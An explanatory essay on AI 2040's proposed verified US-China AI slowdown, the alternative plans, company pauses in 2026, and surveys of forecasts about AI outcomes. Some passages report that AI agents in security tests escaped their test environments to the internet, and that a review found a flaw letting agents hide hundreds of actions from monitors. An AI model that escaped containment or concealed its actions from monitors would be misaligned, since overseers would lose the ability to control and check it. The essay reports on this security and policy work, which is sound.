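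Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that he thinks a pause of a few months would not be enough, because a capable AI might hide its faults and developers might have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, sometimes restarting a training run with a different design. He isn't sure that human researchers could solve alignment in a decade, but he finds it plausible that a billion honest AI researchers thinking at 100 times human speed could do it in a few years. The plan lets the pause continue indefinitely if they can't.

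### Why the team also fears going too slowly

Alexander's main worry about a permanent pause, which might seem safer than one that ends in 2040, is that the deal would collapse. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026 after the two countries had kept some version of it going for decades. He says the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A deal with a 5% chance of collapsing each year would have a 57% chance of lasting from 2029 to 2040 but only an 8% chance of lasting 50 years.

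Delay also gives cheats more time to develop AI in secret. Alexander reports the team's estimate that inspectors would find about 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Meanwhile, chips and algorithms would improve until a university's computers could train a dangerous AI, and inspectors can't monitor every university. A nuclear war or engineered pandemic could also happen during the delay, a risk included in Binder's model of when to launch. Alexander concludes that a delay should last a decade or two.

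Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that the deal could be more dangerous if it later collapsed, because it holds software back from about 2030 while companies keep adding chips. The world's computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If research effort rose in proportion to computing power and λ were 0.6, an intelligence explosion in 2040 would start about 250 times as fast as one in 2030, at least until slow experiments and training runs held it back.

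Kokotajlo accepts that this is a real problem, and mutually assured compute destruction is meant to address it. If the deal failed, the two sides would destroy the new datacenters and return to roughly where they started. But by 2035 in the scenario, AI and robots do about 85% of all work by value. A president who ordered the destruction would wipe out most of the economy and the dividend that most voters live on. Each year, the threat would become less believable and progress harder to reverse.

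### The alternatives

*AI 2040* also describes four other choices that the US could make in 2029.

In Plan B, the US sabotages China's AI program, by cyberattack or by force, and uses the longer lead to work on safety. The team thinks this might gain more time than a slowdown by the US alone, but with a high risk of war. In Plan C, the leading American company gives up part of its lead to work on safety. The US refuses to let Chinese inspectors into its datacenters, so there is no international deal, and rivals soon catch up. The story then continues much like the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. A variant called C+ adds domestic regulation.

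Plan D is a race at nearly full speed, with at least 1% of resources going to safety. AI automates coding in early 2030 and superintelligence arrives a year later. In Plan S, governments shut down frontier development indefinitely. People keep using existing models, and more people can use them because the chips are no longer needed for training.

Eli Lifland, a member of the team, compares the plans in a supplement. Hamamoto reports his median estimates, which assume that the US attempts each plan from early 2029. The last column gives the range of odds from five team members.

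| Plan | Time from AI that automates coding to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that this plan happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through US regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: leading company slows down | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
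| D: race | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |
| S: shut down | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate | No separate estimate |

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is better than Plans B, C and D. He estimates that a great future is about four times as likely under Plan A as under Plan D, mostly because an AI takeover is less likely. If there is no takeover, he puts the chance of a great future at 58% under Plan A and 40% under Plan D.

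Team members' estimates of the chance of avoiding a takeover differ much more under Plan D than under Plan A. They run from 10% (Kokotajlo) to 55% (Ryan Greenblatt) under Plan D, but only from 70% to 81% under Plan A. Extra time matters most if alignment is hard, so people who disagree sharply about its difficulty give similar estimates for a long slowdown. They all helped write the plan, though, so their agreement isn't independent evidence for it.

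Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments adopt Plan A, and compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone. The team also thinks adoption is unlikely. Rodriguez and Cox put the chance of adoption at 5% to 20%, a little higher than Hamamoto's estimate, perhaps because they also count anything similar to Plan A. All five forecasters consider the race the most likely path.

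The team is more sympathetic to Plan S, a shutdown, than its recommendation suggests, and thinks it might be better than Plan A. A shutdown is simpler, so inexpert regulators would be less likely to botch it. But the team expects it to break down within a decade or so, and researchers would have learned less about alignment by then because they would have had only weaker AI to study.

Nate Soares would choose the shutdown, though *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (Zvi, 2026) quotes him as calling Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen. He thinks people who worked with AI on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers and go ahead anyway, and he doubts that Plan A would work as written. But trying it doesn't look completely fatal to him, because it might produce evidence that convinces world leaders to switch to Plan S.

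### Whether the US and China would agree

The team argues that China would have good reasons to sign. Its leaders would share American fears about unemployment and uncontrollable AI, and because they would be losing the race, an enforced tie would improve their position.

Friedman replies in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the same terms would make the deal unacceptable in Washington. China would get American algorithms, time to catch up, and a position near the lead. If the US kept a decisive lead instead, China would see the deal as an attempt to hold it back. Better inspections don't solve this, because the two countries would be arguing about who ends up ahead, not who is cheating.

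The strongest political objection to the plan is that an American president would accept its terms only if losing control of AI seemed worse than losing the lead. The scenario assumes that a president will believe this by 2029, after a series of frightening incidents. Verification does not make a president more likely to believe it.

Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* describes Chinese developers as less focused on AGI and more interested in using AI for economic growth. If so, China would give up little by accepting a ceiling at expert level, but it would also have less reason to sign an agreement out of fear of superintelligence.

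China might sign the deal and cheat by running a secret project. AI Futures Project estimates that such a project would have less than a 10% chance of success in the scenario, too low to be worth trying. A reader of its blog replied that China's real goal could be to slow America down, in which case the deal would help China even if the secret project failed. That is a fair point, although the deal would also limit China's known projects.

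Kokotajlo's favorite precedent for cooperation between rivals is the Second World War, when the US and the Soviet Union planned campaigns together while Soviet agents spied on the American atomic bomb project. It shows that rivals can cooperate without trust, but both countries were already fighting Germany. A danger that many officials still doubt would not unite rivals in the same way. In September 2026 the US announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a continuing dialogue, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. These are first steps, and they fall far short of letting foreign inspectors into datacenters.

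Kokotajlo has since changed the order of his proposals, and now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to adopt similar rules. He argues that this would slow China as well, since much Chinese progress builds on American models and methods. If he is wrong about that, the US would lose some of its lead before negotiations began.

### Who would control the slowdown

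A deal that prevents a few companies from controlling AI could give that control to the US and Chinese governments. They would set the limit on AI development, and Alexander describes other countries as observers without a real vote. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an online critique, praises the plan's openness but calls it only half a deal. The plan explains in detail how governments would see every chip and how they could destroy one another's, but it includes almost no procedures they would have to follow when deciding what people may do with those chips.

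Kokotajlo replies that there would be no single world regulator. Each country would regulate its own companies, and open research would let outsiders check what values those companies put into their AI. He compares this to food ingredient labels. Openness would make it much harder to give an AI secret loyalties, but it wouldn't stop a government from openly using AI against its own people, so the missing procedures matter.

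In the plan's ending, as Alexander describes it, governments in 2040 give aligned AI systems the final say over a few critical powers, such as nuclear weapons. Presidents still decide policy, but the AI systems would refuse to help with a coup. By then, people could no longer shut all the systems down. Whether this counts as a benign takeoff depends on whether the systems keep leaving policy to people, and nobody could force them to if they stopped. Richard Ngo, who helped critique drafts of the plan, wanted a slower handover, and Zvi reports that the team would prefer one too.

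### If AI progress stalls anyway

Many critics reject the premise. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Zvi quotes, finds the scenario so implausible that he doesn't know where to begin. He thinks people who expect superintelligence imagine a nearly all-powerful being. Zvi answers that anyone who thinks superintelligence is far away should oppose Plan A and say so plainly.

If AI never approached expert level, some parts of the plan would do much more harm than others. A ceiling at that level would do almost none, and the training pause and inspections would do some. Compulsory publication could do much more, because a company that must give its methods to competitors has less reason to spend billions on finding them. A government unsure about superintelligence could therefore start by counting chips and requiring safety reports, and delay the more harmful measures until it had stronger evidence.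 Greenblatt thinks partial versions of the plan would still help.

### What patients would lose

Alexander tells accelerationists that Plan A, despite slowing AI development, would bring progress sooner than they expect. If Marc Andreessen wants a cure for cancer by 2050, Alexander says, Plan A would deliver one by 2035. But this compares Plan A with what Alexander thinks accelerationists expect, while the comparison that matters to patients is with the same AI at full speed.

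By the scenario's dates, the race produces AI better than top human experts in late 2030, about five years earlier than Plan A does. At the current rate, about 310 million people would die in those five years. Medicine couldn't save most of them, because even very capable AI would need time for experiments and trials. If getting the AI earlier would have saved a tenth of them, the delay would cause 31 million deaths, equal to about 0.4% of the people now alive. The slowdown would then save more lives than it lost if it lowered the risk of human extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. Even if all 310 million could have been saved, the threshold would be under 4 points.

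Lifland's estimates imply that slowing down would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by 47 percentage points. Even if that figure is far too high, the slowdown would still be worthwhile. The case for delay fails only if slowing down barely reduces the risk, which could happen if alignment turned out to be easy, the deal collapsed, or nobody used the time well.

Patients would probably lose much less in the second half of the delay, from 2035 to 2040, when they would have expert-level AI but not superintelligence. Amodei's "virtual biologist" needs only roughly expert-level ability, and a superintelligence would still have to wait for many of the same trials. Patients would lose more in this period if superintelligence could replace trials with simulations of the human body, or solve problems, such as aging, that a billion expert-level researchers could not.

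### What happened in 2026

Soon after *AI 2040* appeared, employees of AI companies made a similar proposal. Hamamoto reports that in late July more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to deliberately set the pace of automated AI development. The signatures show that the worry has spread well beyond campaign groups to people who may lose money if their employers slow down.

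On August 5, AI Futures Project published some options for the US alone:

- a temporary pause in making frontier models more capable, including models that companies use only internally
- minimum shares of computing power for customers (perhaps 70%) and for published safety work (perhaps 25%)
- a limit on the models that may automate AI research, such as only those at least nine months old
- a maximum level of risk, which outside assessors would enforce

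After the Hugging Face attack and the other incidents of the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped some of their own work:

| Company | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned frontier training run | Until August 28 |
| Anthropic | Tests of its models' hacking skills by outside organizations, and its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
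| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until October 1 |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains the August pause as time to strengthen the company's defenses and extend its monitoring. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. This is an example of what Kokotajlo calls a safety tax, and a company that skipped it would have more computing left for racing its competitors.

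OpenAI announced on October 23 that it had resumed training on October 1 after its September pause, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their own test environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that some agents escaped to the live internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws. OpenAI then fixed the flaws and said it found no easy way for agents to get out without its monitors noticing.

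A separate review by METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified this.

These pauses gave engineers time to find real faults, but they are weak evidence that companies would accept a long slowdown. At the recent rate of 14 points a year on Epoch's index, 11 days of progress amounts to about 0.4 points. OpenAI also decided for itself when to stop and start again.

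### Amodei's request for more time

On September 12, between OpenAI's two pauses, Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked for "an extra year or two" and proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the companies would coordinate the pace of progress, and governments would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

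Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also bring in outside evaluators, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. Bringing in evaluators is easier than carrying out the rest of Amodei's proposal, since they can observe a company without slowing it. Coordinating the pace would require each company to give something up, and competitors who agreed to hold back a product could face antitrust suits.

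Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that he pointed to Meta's own decision to hold back a model. His example shows that a company can act alone when it finds a fault in its product, but it doesn't address the danger that arises when each company moves faster than it would like because the others do.

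Donald Trump rejected the idea of slowing AI development. He said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, Axios reported, and later that the US was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. He signed the White House Accord at the end of September, but it does not set a pace for development. The FRONTIER Act doesn't either, although Lori Trahan's version includes audits of automated AI research that could give a later government the information it would need to set a limit.

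On September 30, Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee about a more direct limit. He cited estimates that the leading companies use about half their computing power for AI research, and suggested cutting this to about 10%. If research effort fell fivefold and λ were 0.6, software would improve at about 38% of its present speed, so progress that now takes a year would take about 2.6 years. That is close to the extra time Amodei wants, and customers would get the use of the spare chips.

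Amodei also wrote the best-known optimistic essay about AI, *Machines of Loving Grace*, and his two positions are mostly consistent. The essay predicts what would happen in the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives, "if everything goes right", but it doesn't argue that powerful AI should arrive as soon as possible. If it came in 2029 instead of 2027, the century of medical progress he predicts would finish around 2039 instead of 2037. People would die because of the delay, but he could reasonably accept that to improve the odds of getting the benefits at all.

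His view of how AI would improve has changed. In 2024 he assumed that powerful AI would speed up AI research less than readers might imagine. In September 2026 he wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". If so, society has less time to adjust to each level of AI ability, and progress may be faster than his original timetable, which was already close to the fastest change he thought people could absorb. His own company's models had also broken into real organizations, which probably made it harder to assume that safety work would keep up.

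The two essays conflict more over China. In 2024 Amodei wanted democracies to gain a lead in powerful AI and use it as leverage. A slowdown that covered only American companies would shrink that lead, while one that included China would require the US to bargain with the government he fears most. He could avoid the conflict if the US had a lead of more than two years to draw on, but the US has no such lead in *AI 2040* or in *AI 2027*, where China is only months behind.

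Critics can also point out that Anthropic would benefit if a slowdown kept its competitors from advancing while its own models were among the best. That is a good reason to have outsiders set and check the pace, but it isn't evidence that Amodei is wrong about the danger.

Whether one or two years would be enough depends on how quickly safety research reduces the risk. Suppose the risk of launching superintelligence starts at 20%. If safety work removes half of the remaining risk each year, two more years would cut it to 5%. If it removes only a tenth each year, the risk would still be about 16% after two years and about 7% after Kokotajlo's decade.

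## How likely forecasters think a benign takeoff is

Nobody appears to have asked a large group of forecasters how likely a benign takeoff is. Researchers have asked separately when AI will match people, what that would do to the economy, and whether the long-run result will be good or bad. Different groups answered these questions, and the wording varied a lot, so the answers don't combine neatly into one probability.

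METR (2025) came closest to asking about several links at once, in a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, how much AI progress might accelerate and how that would affect society. With only 18 respondents, the survey can show where forecasters disagree but not what forecasters in general believe.

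### When AI might match people

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from April and May. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert sees a 25% chance that it happens by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Multiplying each of these by 80% gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

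Under the panel's demanding definition, AGI has to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as a person.

In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, gave much earlier dates of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". Weakly general AI requires one system to pass a few specific tests, including a conversation test and an old video game. The second milestone adds harder tests, such as using a robot to assemble a model car.

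AI Futures Project forecasts when companies will automate their own work. One of its milestones is an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, moved the team's dates slightly earlier. Kokotajlo gives even odds that AI will do all AI research by the end of 2028. That milestone is later than the automated coder but still much narrower than the panel's AGI.

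The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the fourth round, carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts invited people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis used 1,580 of the responses. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

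| Forecast | What has to exist | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One system that passes a few set tests | August 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | AI that does all AI research | End of 2028 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | A system that passes harder tests, including one with a robot | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, in Portfolio | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
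| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI, if most of the panel ever agrees it exists | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050 |
| AI Impacts, in Portfolio | Machines that could fully automate every occupation | 2098 |

The two AI Impacts dates come from the same survey but are 56 years apart, even though machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every job. The survey's organizers are not sure why. A forecast date therefore means little without the exact question, and the gap between Metaculus and the expert panel is much smaller than it looks.

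An arrival date also doesn't show how fast the world would change afterward. A takeoff that began in 2050 could still be over by 2055. In its best question on this, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how AI in 2040 will compare with past technologies. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that it will be a "technology of the century", like electricity, a 24% chance that it will be a technology of the millennium, like agriculture, and an 11% chance that it will rank with the rise of humans. The last two add up to a 35% chance that AI will be bigger than electricity within about 14 years. Superforecasters put that combined chance at 31.5%.

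In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the same panel had earlier estimated that 23% of panelists would later choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress by 2030. This isn't the probability of rapid progress, since someone certain that 23% would choose "rapid" and 77% would choose "slow" would give "rapid" almost no chance of being the majority's choice. The institute corrected its description of the figure after readers pointed this out.

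### Why economists expect modest growth even from rapid progress

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, separates forecasts of AI's capabilities from forecasts of its economic effects. The survey covered 69 economists, 27 people who work at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Answering took eight hours on average.

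Participants considered slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, research that used to take years takes months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. AI also has to do these things as cheaply and reliably as people do. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average, superforecasters 12.6% and the public 18.1%.

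The median participant in each group then gave these figures for yearly US growth:

| Group | All things considered, late 2040s | If progress is rapid, 2025–2029 | If progress is rapid, late 2040s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI company staff and policy researchers | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

Even 5.3% is far below what growth models predict for nearly complete automation. The economists most often attributed the gap to the delay before a new technology has a noticeable effect on productivity, which lasted decades for electricity, cars and personal computers. The scenario specifies only what AI can do, not how widely people use it. Economists also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an aging population, lower immigration and trade wars. Some thought rapid progress could reduce growth if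 it caused unrest or drove many people out of work.

These reasons easily explain the figures for 2025 to 2029, since most of those years would pass before the scenario's AI existed. They explain the figures for the late 2040s less well, because by then companies would have had some fifteen years to adopt machines that could do most work. An aging population slows growth mainly by leaving fewer workers, and in this scenario machines could make up the shortfall. Delay is still a good argument for the later figures, but only if the delay is very long.

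In the economists' rapid scenario, output in 2050 is 25% higher than in their main forecast. The share of adults working or looking for work falls from 62% to 55%, with about 10 million jobs lost to AI, and the richest tenth of households own 80% of wealth, up from 71% in 2023. Most adults still work, so few readers would call this a takeoff.

Medians don't show how likely forecasters think extreme outcomes are. If AI progress is rapid, the typical economist sees a 10% chance that growth in the late 2040s will exceed 7%. Multiplying that by the 14% chance of rapid progress gives about a 1.4% chance of both, which suggests that economists consider explosive growth through rapid AI progress very unlikely. But a benign takeoff doesn't require explosive growth, and these forecasts don't measure improvements in health.

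Karger and colleagues also found that economic forecasts differed mainly because participants disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, not how quickly AI would improve. Cunningham had argued the reverse. If the survey is right, better AI models alone won't resolve the disagreement about growth, and economists will need evidence of how companies use them. But only about 3% of the experts contacted completed the survey, and people willing to spend eight hours on it may not be typical.

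Forecasts about science are much less informative. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) report that 98% of the scientists they surveyed expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. All the respondents use ChatGPT through a program for academics run by OpenAI, which also conducted the study. The 98% includes anyone who expects faster discovery, whether 5% faster or ten times as fast.

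### Whether people expect a good outcome

AI Impacts asks researchers how likely it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This outcome is close to a catastrophic takeoff, except that it could happen slowly. In 2023 the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In the December 2024 survey the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%, as Portfolio reports. The small rise in the mean is a better guide to the change in opinion than the doubling of the median, because people tend to answer in round numbers and a fairly small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%.

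Researchers also disagree widely. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of them gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. His conclusion that the field can't agree on anything is a little too strong, because about half of the researchers gave at least 10%, which is a substantial risk.

The remaining 90% in a median answer includes futures in which AI never becomes very capable, improves life slowly, or helps a dictator stay in power, so it isn't the chance of a benign takeoff.

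Another AI Impacts question is closer to this scenario. Researchers were told to assume that machines eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes. These range from "extremely good", such as rapid growth in human flourishing, to "extremely bad", such as human extinction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which covers the 2023 survey, reports that 68% of researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. But 48% of this group gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of those who thought bad outcomes more likely gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

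In these surveys, the answer closest to a benign takeoff is "extremely good", but researchers could choose it for a future in which people flourish under a kind dictator. Portfolio reports that roughly 70% of researchers had substantial or extreme concern about a political risk, authoritarian governments using AI to control their populations, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. News coverage pays less attention to hopeful outcomes. Portfolio, for example, gives several figures for extinction or disempowerment but none for extremely good outcomes.

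*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how 272 experts judged 24 AI risks in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if the world carried on as usual. The study's examples of a catastrophe include a loss of more than $100 billion, about 0.3% of yearly US output, so the world could have several catastrophes of that size and still end up with a benign takeoff. The results for a world that takes practical precautions are more relevant, because five risks stayed above 10% even then, including the centralization of power and a combined category of inequality and unemployment.

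Other surveys ask more generally whether AI will be good or bad:

| Survey | Group | Share expecting a positive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026: effect on the US over 20 years | Superforecasters | 69.8% |
| The same | Experts | 57.5% |
| The same | Public | 42.0% |
| Pew Research Center, 2025: effect on the US over 20 years | Experts | 56% |
| The same | Public | 17% |
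| Cybernews, October 2026: long-term effect on humanity | 103 AI researchers | 48.5% |
| *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, November 2026: long-term effect | People who work with AI | 33% |
| The same | Public | 10% |

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports the Cybernews poll, in which 9.7% of researchers expected AI to have an extremely negative effect. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) compares its results with Pew's. There was no specific area, including medicine, in which a majority of the public expected AI to do more good than harm.

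Experts are more hopeful than the public in all three surveys that asked both. The public's answers differ greatly between surveys, even between two that asked about the same country and period. The Forecasting Research Institute's public panel has answered AI questions repeatedly, so its members may be more interested in AI than most people. The answer options may matter too, since someone with mixed feelings will choose a middle option if there is one.

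### A rough combined estimate

The 35% chance of something bigger than electricity by 2040 roughly covers the first two parts of a benign takeoff, a large change and a fast one. If the 57.5% of experts who expect a positive effect were also the probability of a good outcome, the scenario would have about a 20% chance:

35% × 57.5% ≈ 20%

This calculation wrongly treats the share of experts who expect a good outcome as the probability of one. If every expert thought a good outcome was 55% likely, they might all say they expected one, and the share would be 100%. The 57.5% also includes people who expect only a "somewhat positive" effect on the United States, whether change is fast or slow.

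Eli Lifland gives *AI 2040*'s plans odds of a "great future" that range from 10% for a race to 42% for a verified slowdown. These odds are closer to the missing probability, and using them instead of 57.5% gives a range of about 4% to 15%. But Lifland expects faster and more dangerous AI than most of the panel does, so the result combines the beliefs of people who disagree about the basic facts.

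A figure between 4% and 20% is therefore a fair reading of what forecasters have said, but no one has made that forecast. The largest gap is that none of these surveys covers how likely people are to keep control of their own affairs if AI makes them rich and healthy.

### How earlier predictions have done

Vernor Vinge predicted in 1993 that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years. That prediction has probably failed, since 2023 passed without it, but his wider window runs until 2030 and is still open. Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI in 2029, longevity escape velocity in about 2030 to 2032, and the merger of humans with machines in 2045. None of these dates has arrived. The longevity prediction looks the least likely to come true, because a treatment for aging would have to show its effects within about five years.

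Kurzweil has kept the 2029 date since 2005, and AI researchers' forecasts have moved closer to it. Their median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2061 in AI Impacts' first survey, then 2059, 2047 and 2042. Good forecasters should move their dates later about as often as earlier. Researchers moved theirs earlier three times in a row, which suggests they kept underestimating AI.

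Dario Amodei wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could come "as early as 2026". By December 2026, no company had publicly shown a system that met his whole definition. That doesn't make his forecast wrong, because he gave 2026 as the early end of a range, and it will be hard to judge it wrong until he names a late end.

*AI 2027* is easier to check because it describes 2025 and 2026 in detail. AI Futures Project graded its own scenario and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later at about 75%. The scenario was published in April 2025 and places the committee's vote about 30 months later. At 75% of the predicted pace, the vote would come after 40 months, in August 2028, and at 65%, in early 2029. The scenario was too fast, but a delay of about a year is small for such an extreme forecast. The grades cover only the early part of the story, before AI takes over research,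 so they are weak evidence about whether the rest will happen.

Experts with later dates have instead underestimated the pace of progress. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The starting figure was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours, just short of the median forecast with more than seven months of the year left.

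Forecasters who expect AI to advance quickly have done better on some of these narrow questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* checks predictions from a group in which half expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030. The group's median forecasts were mostly accurate for tests related to AI research. Three-quarters of the group also gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, but accurate forecasts of test scores are little evidence of skill at predicting such outcomes.

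The record therefore gives some reason to expect AI to gain abilities earlier than experts predict. It is almost no help in judging predictions about economic growth, medicine or politics, because the dates for the important ones have not yet arrived.

### What scenarios are good for

People often find a detailed story more believable than a plain claim, even though each added detail makes the story less likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group to estimate the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break in relations. An invasion followed by a break can't be more likely than a break alone, but the second group gave the higher probability because the invasion gave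 them a reason to imagine the break.

The leaked memo and the 6–4 vote in *AI 2027* have the same effect, as do the yearly dividend payments in *AI 2040*. Readers can guard against it by asking how likely the outcome would seem without the story. But a story can also draw their attention to a real route to the outcome, one they had overlooked, and in that case they should raise their estimate.

Some organizations avoid the problem by writing several scenarios and giving none of them a probability. CFG's multiple endings, for example, make readers less likely to treat any one of them as the prediction. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives British officials five futures for testing their policies. The office starts from six uncertainties, including how capable AI becomes, how secure it is and how far countries cooperate.

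None of the five scenarios is a benign takeoff. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at nearly every mental task from 2029, and decades of scientific breakthroughs happen within years, but the AI systems have hidden goals and significant control over critical systems. In "Augmented Growth", AI is mostly safe and the economy booms, but AI only matches most people at most mental tasks.

The office may still consider a benign takeoff possible. It says that better futures are possible with the right policies, and it left out any action by the British government so that officials could test such actions against the scenarios. Even so, officials who used only these five scenarios would have little occasion to plan for a fast takeoff that went well. They might not ask, for example, whether drug regulators could handle ten times as many applications.

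*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), recommends using forecasts in much the same way. AI models wrote most of the first draft, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it. The review finds that forecasters have too few settled predictions to show whose methods work. It argues that governments should prepare for AI as military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is.

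The review also recommends that forecasters estimate how a decision would change the odds. A government can't decide what to do based only on a forecast that a benign takeoff has a 20% chance. Estimates that faster drug trials would raise the chance to 22%, or that a verified slowdown would raise it to 30%, would be much more useful, even if they were rough.

Sarma and colleagues suggest choosing in advance which events should make governments change their plans. Two examples are AI independently completing software projects that last several weeks and AI automating more than half of AI research. In August 2026, Anthropic put the share of research that Claude "leads" at 26%, but a government that wanted to act at 50% would first have to decide what to count and who should count it.
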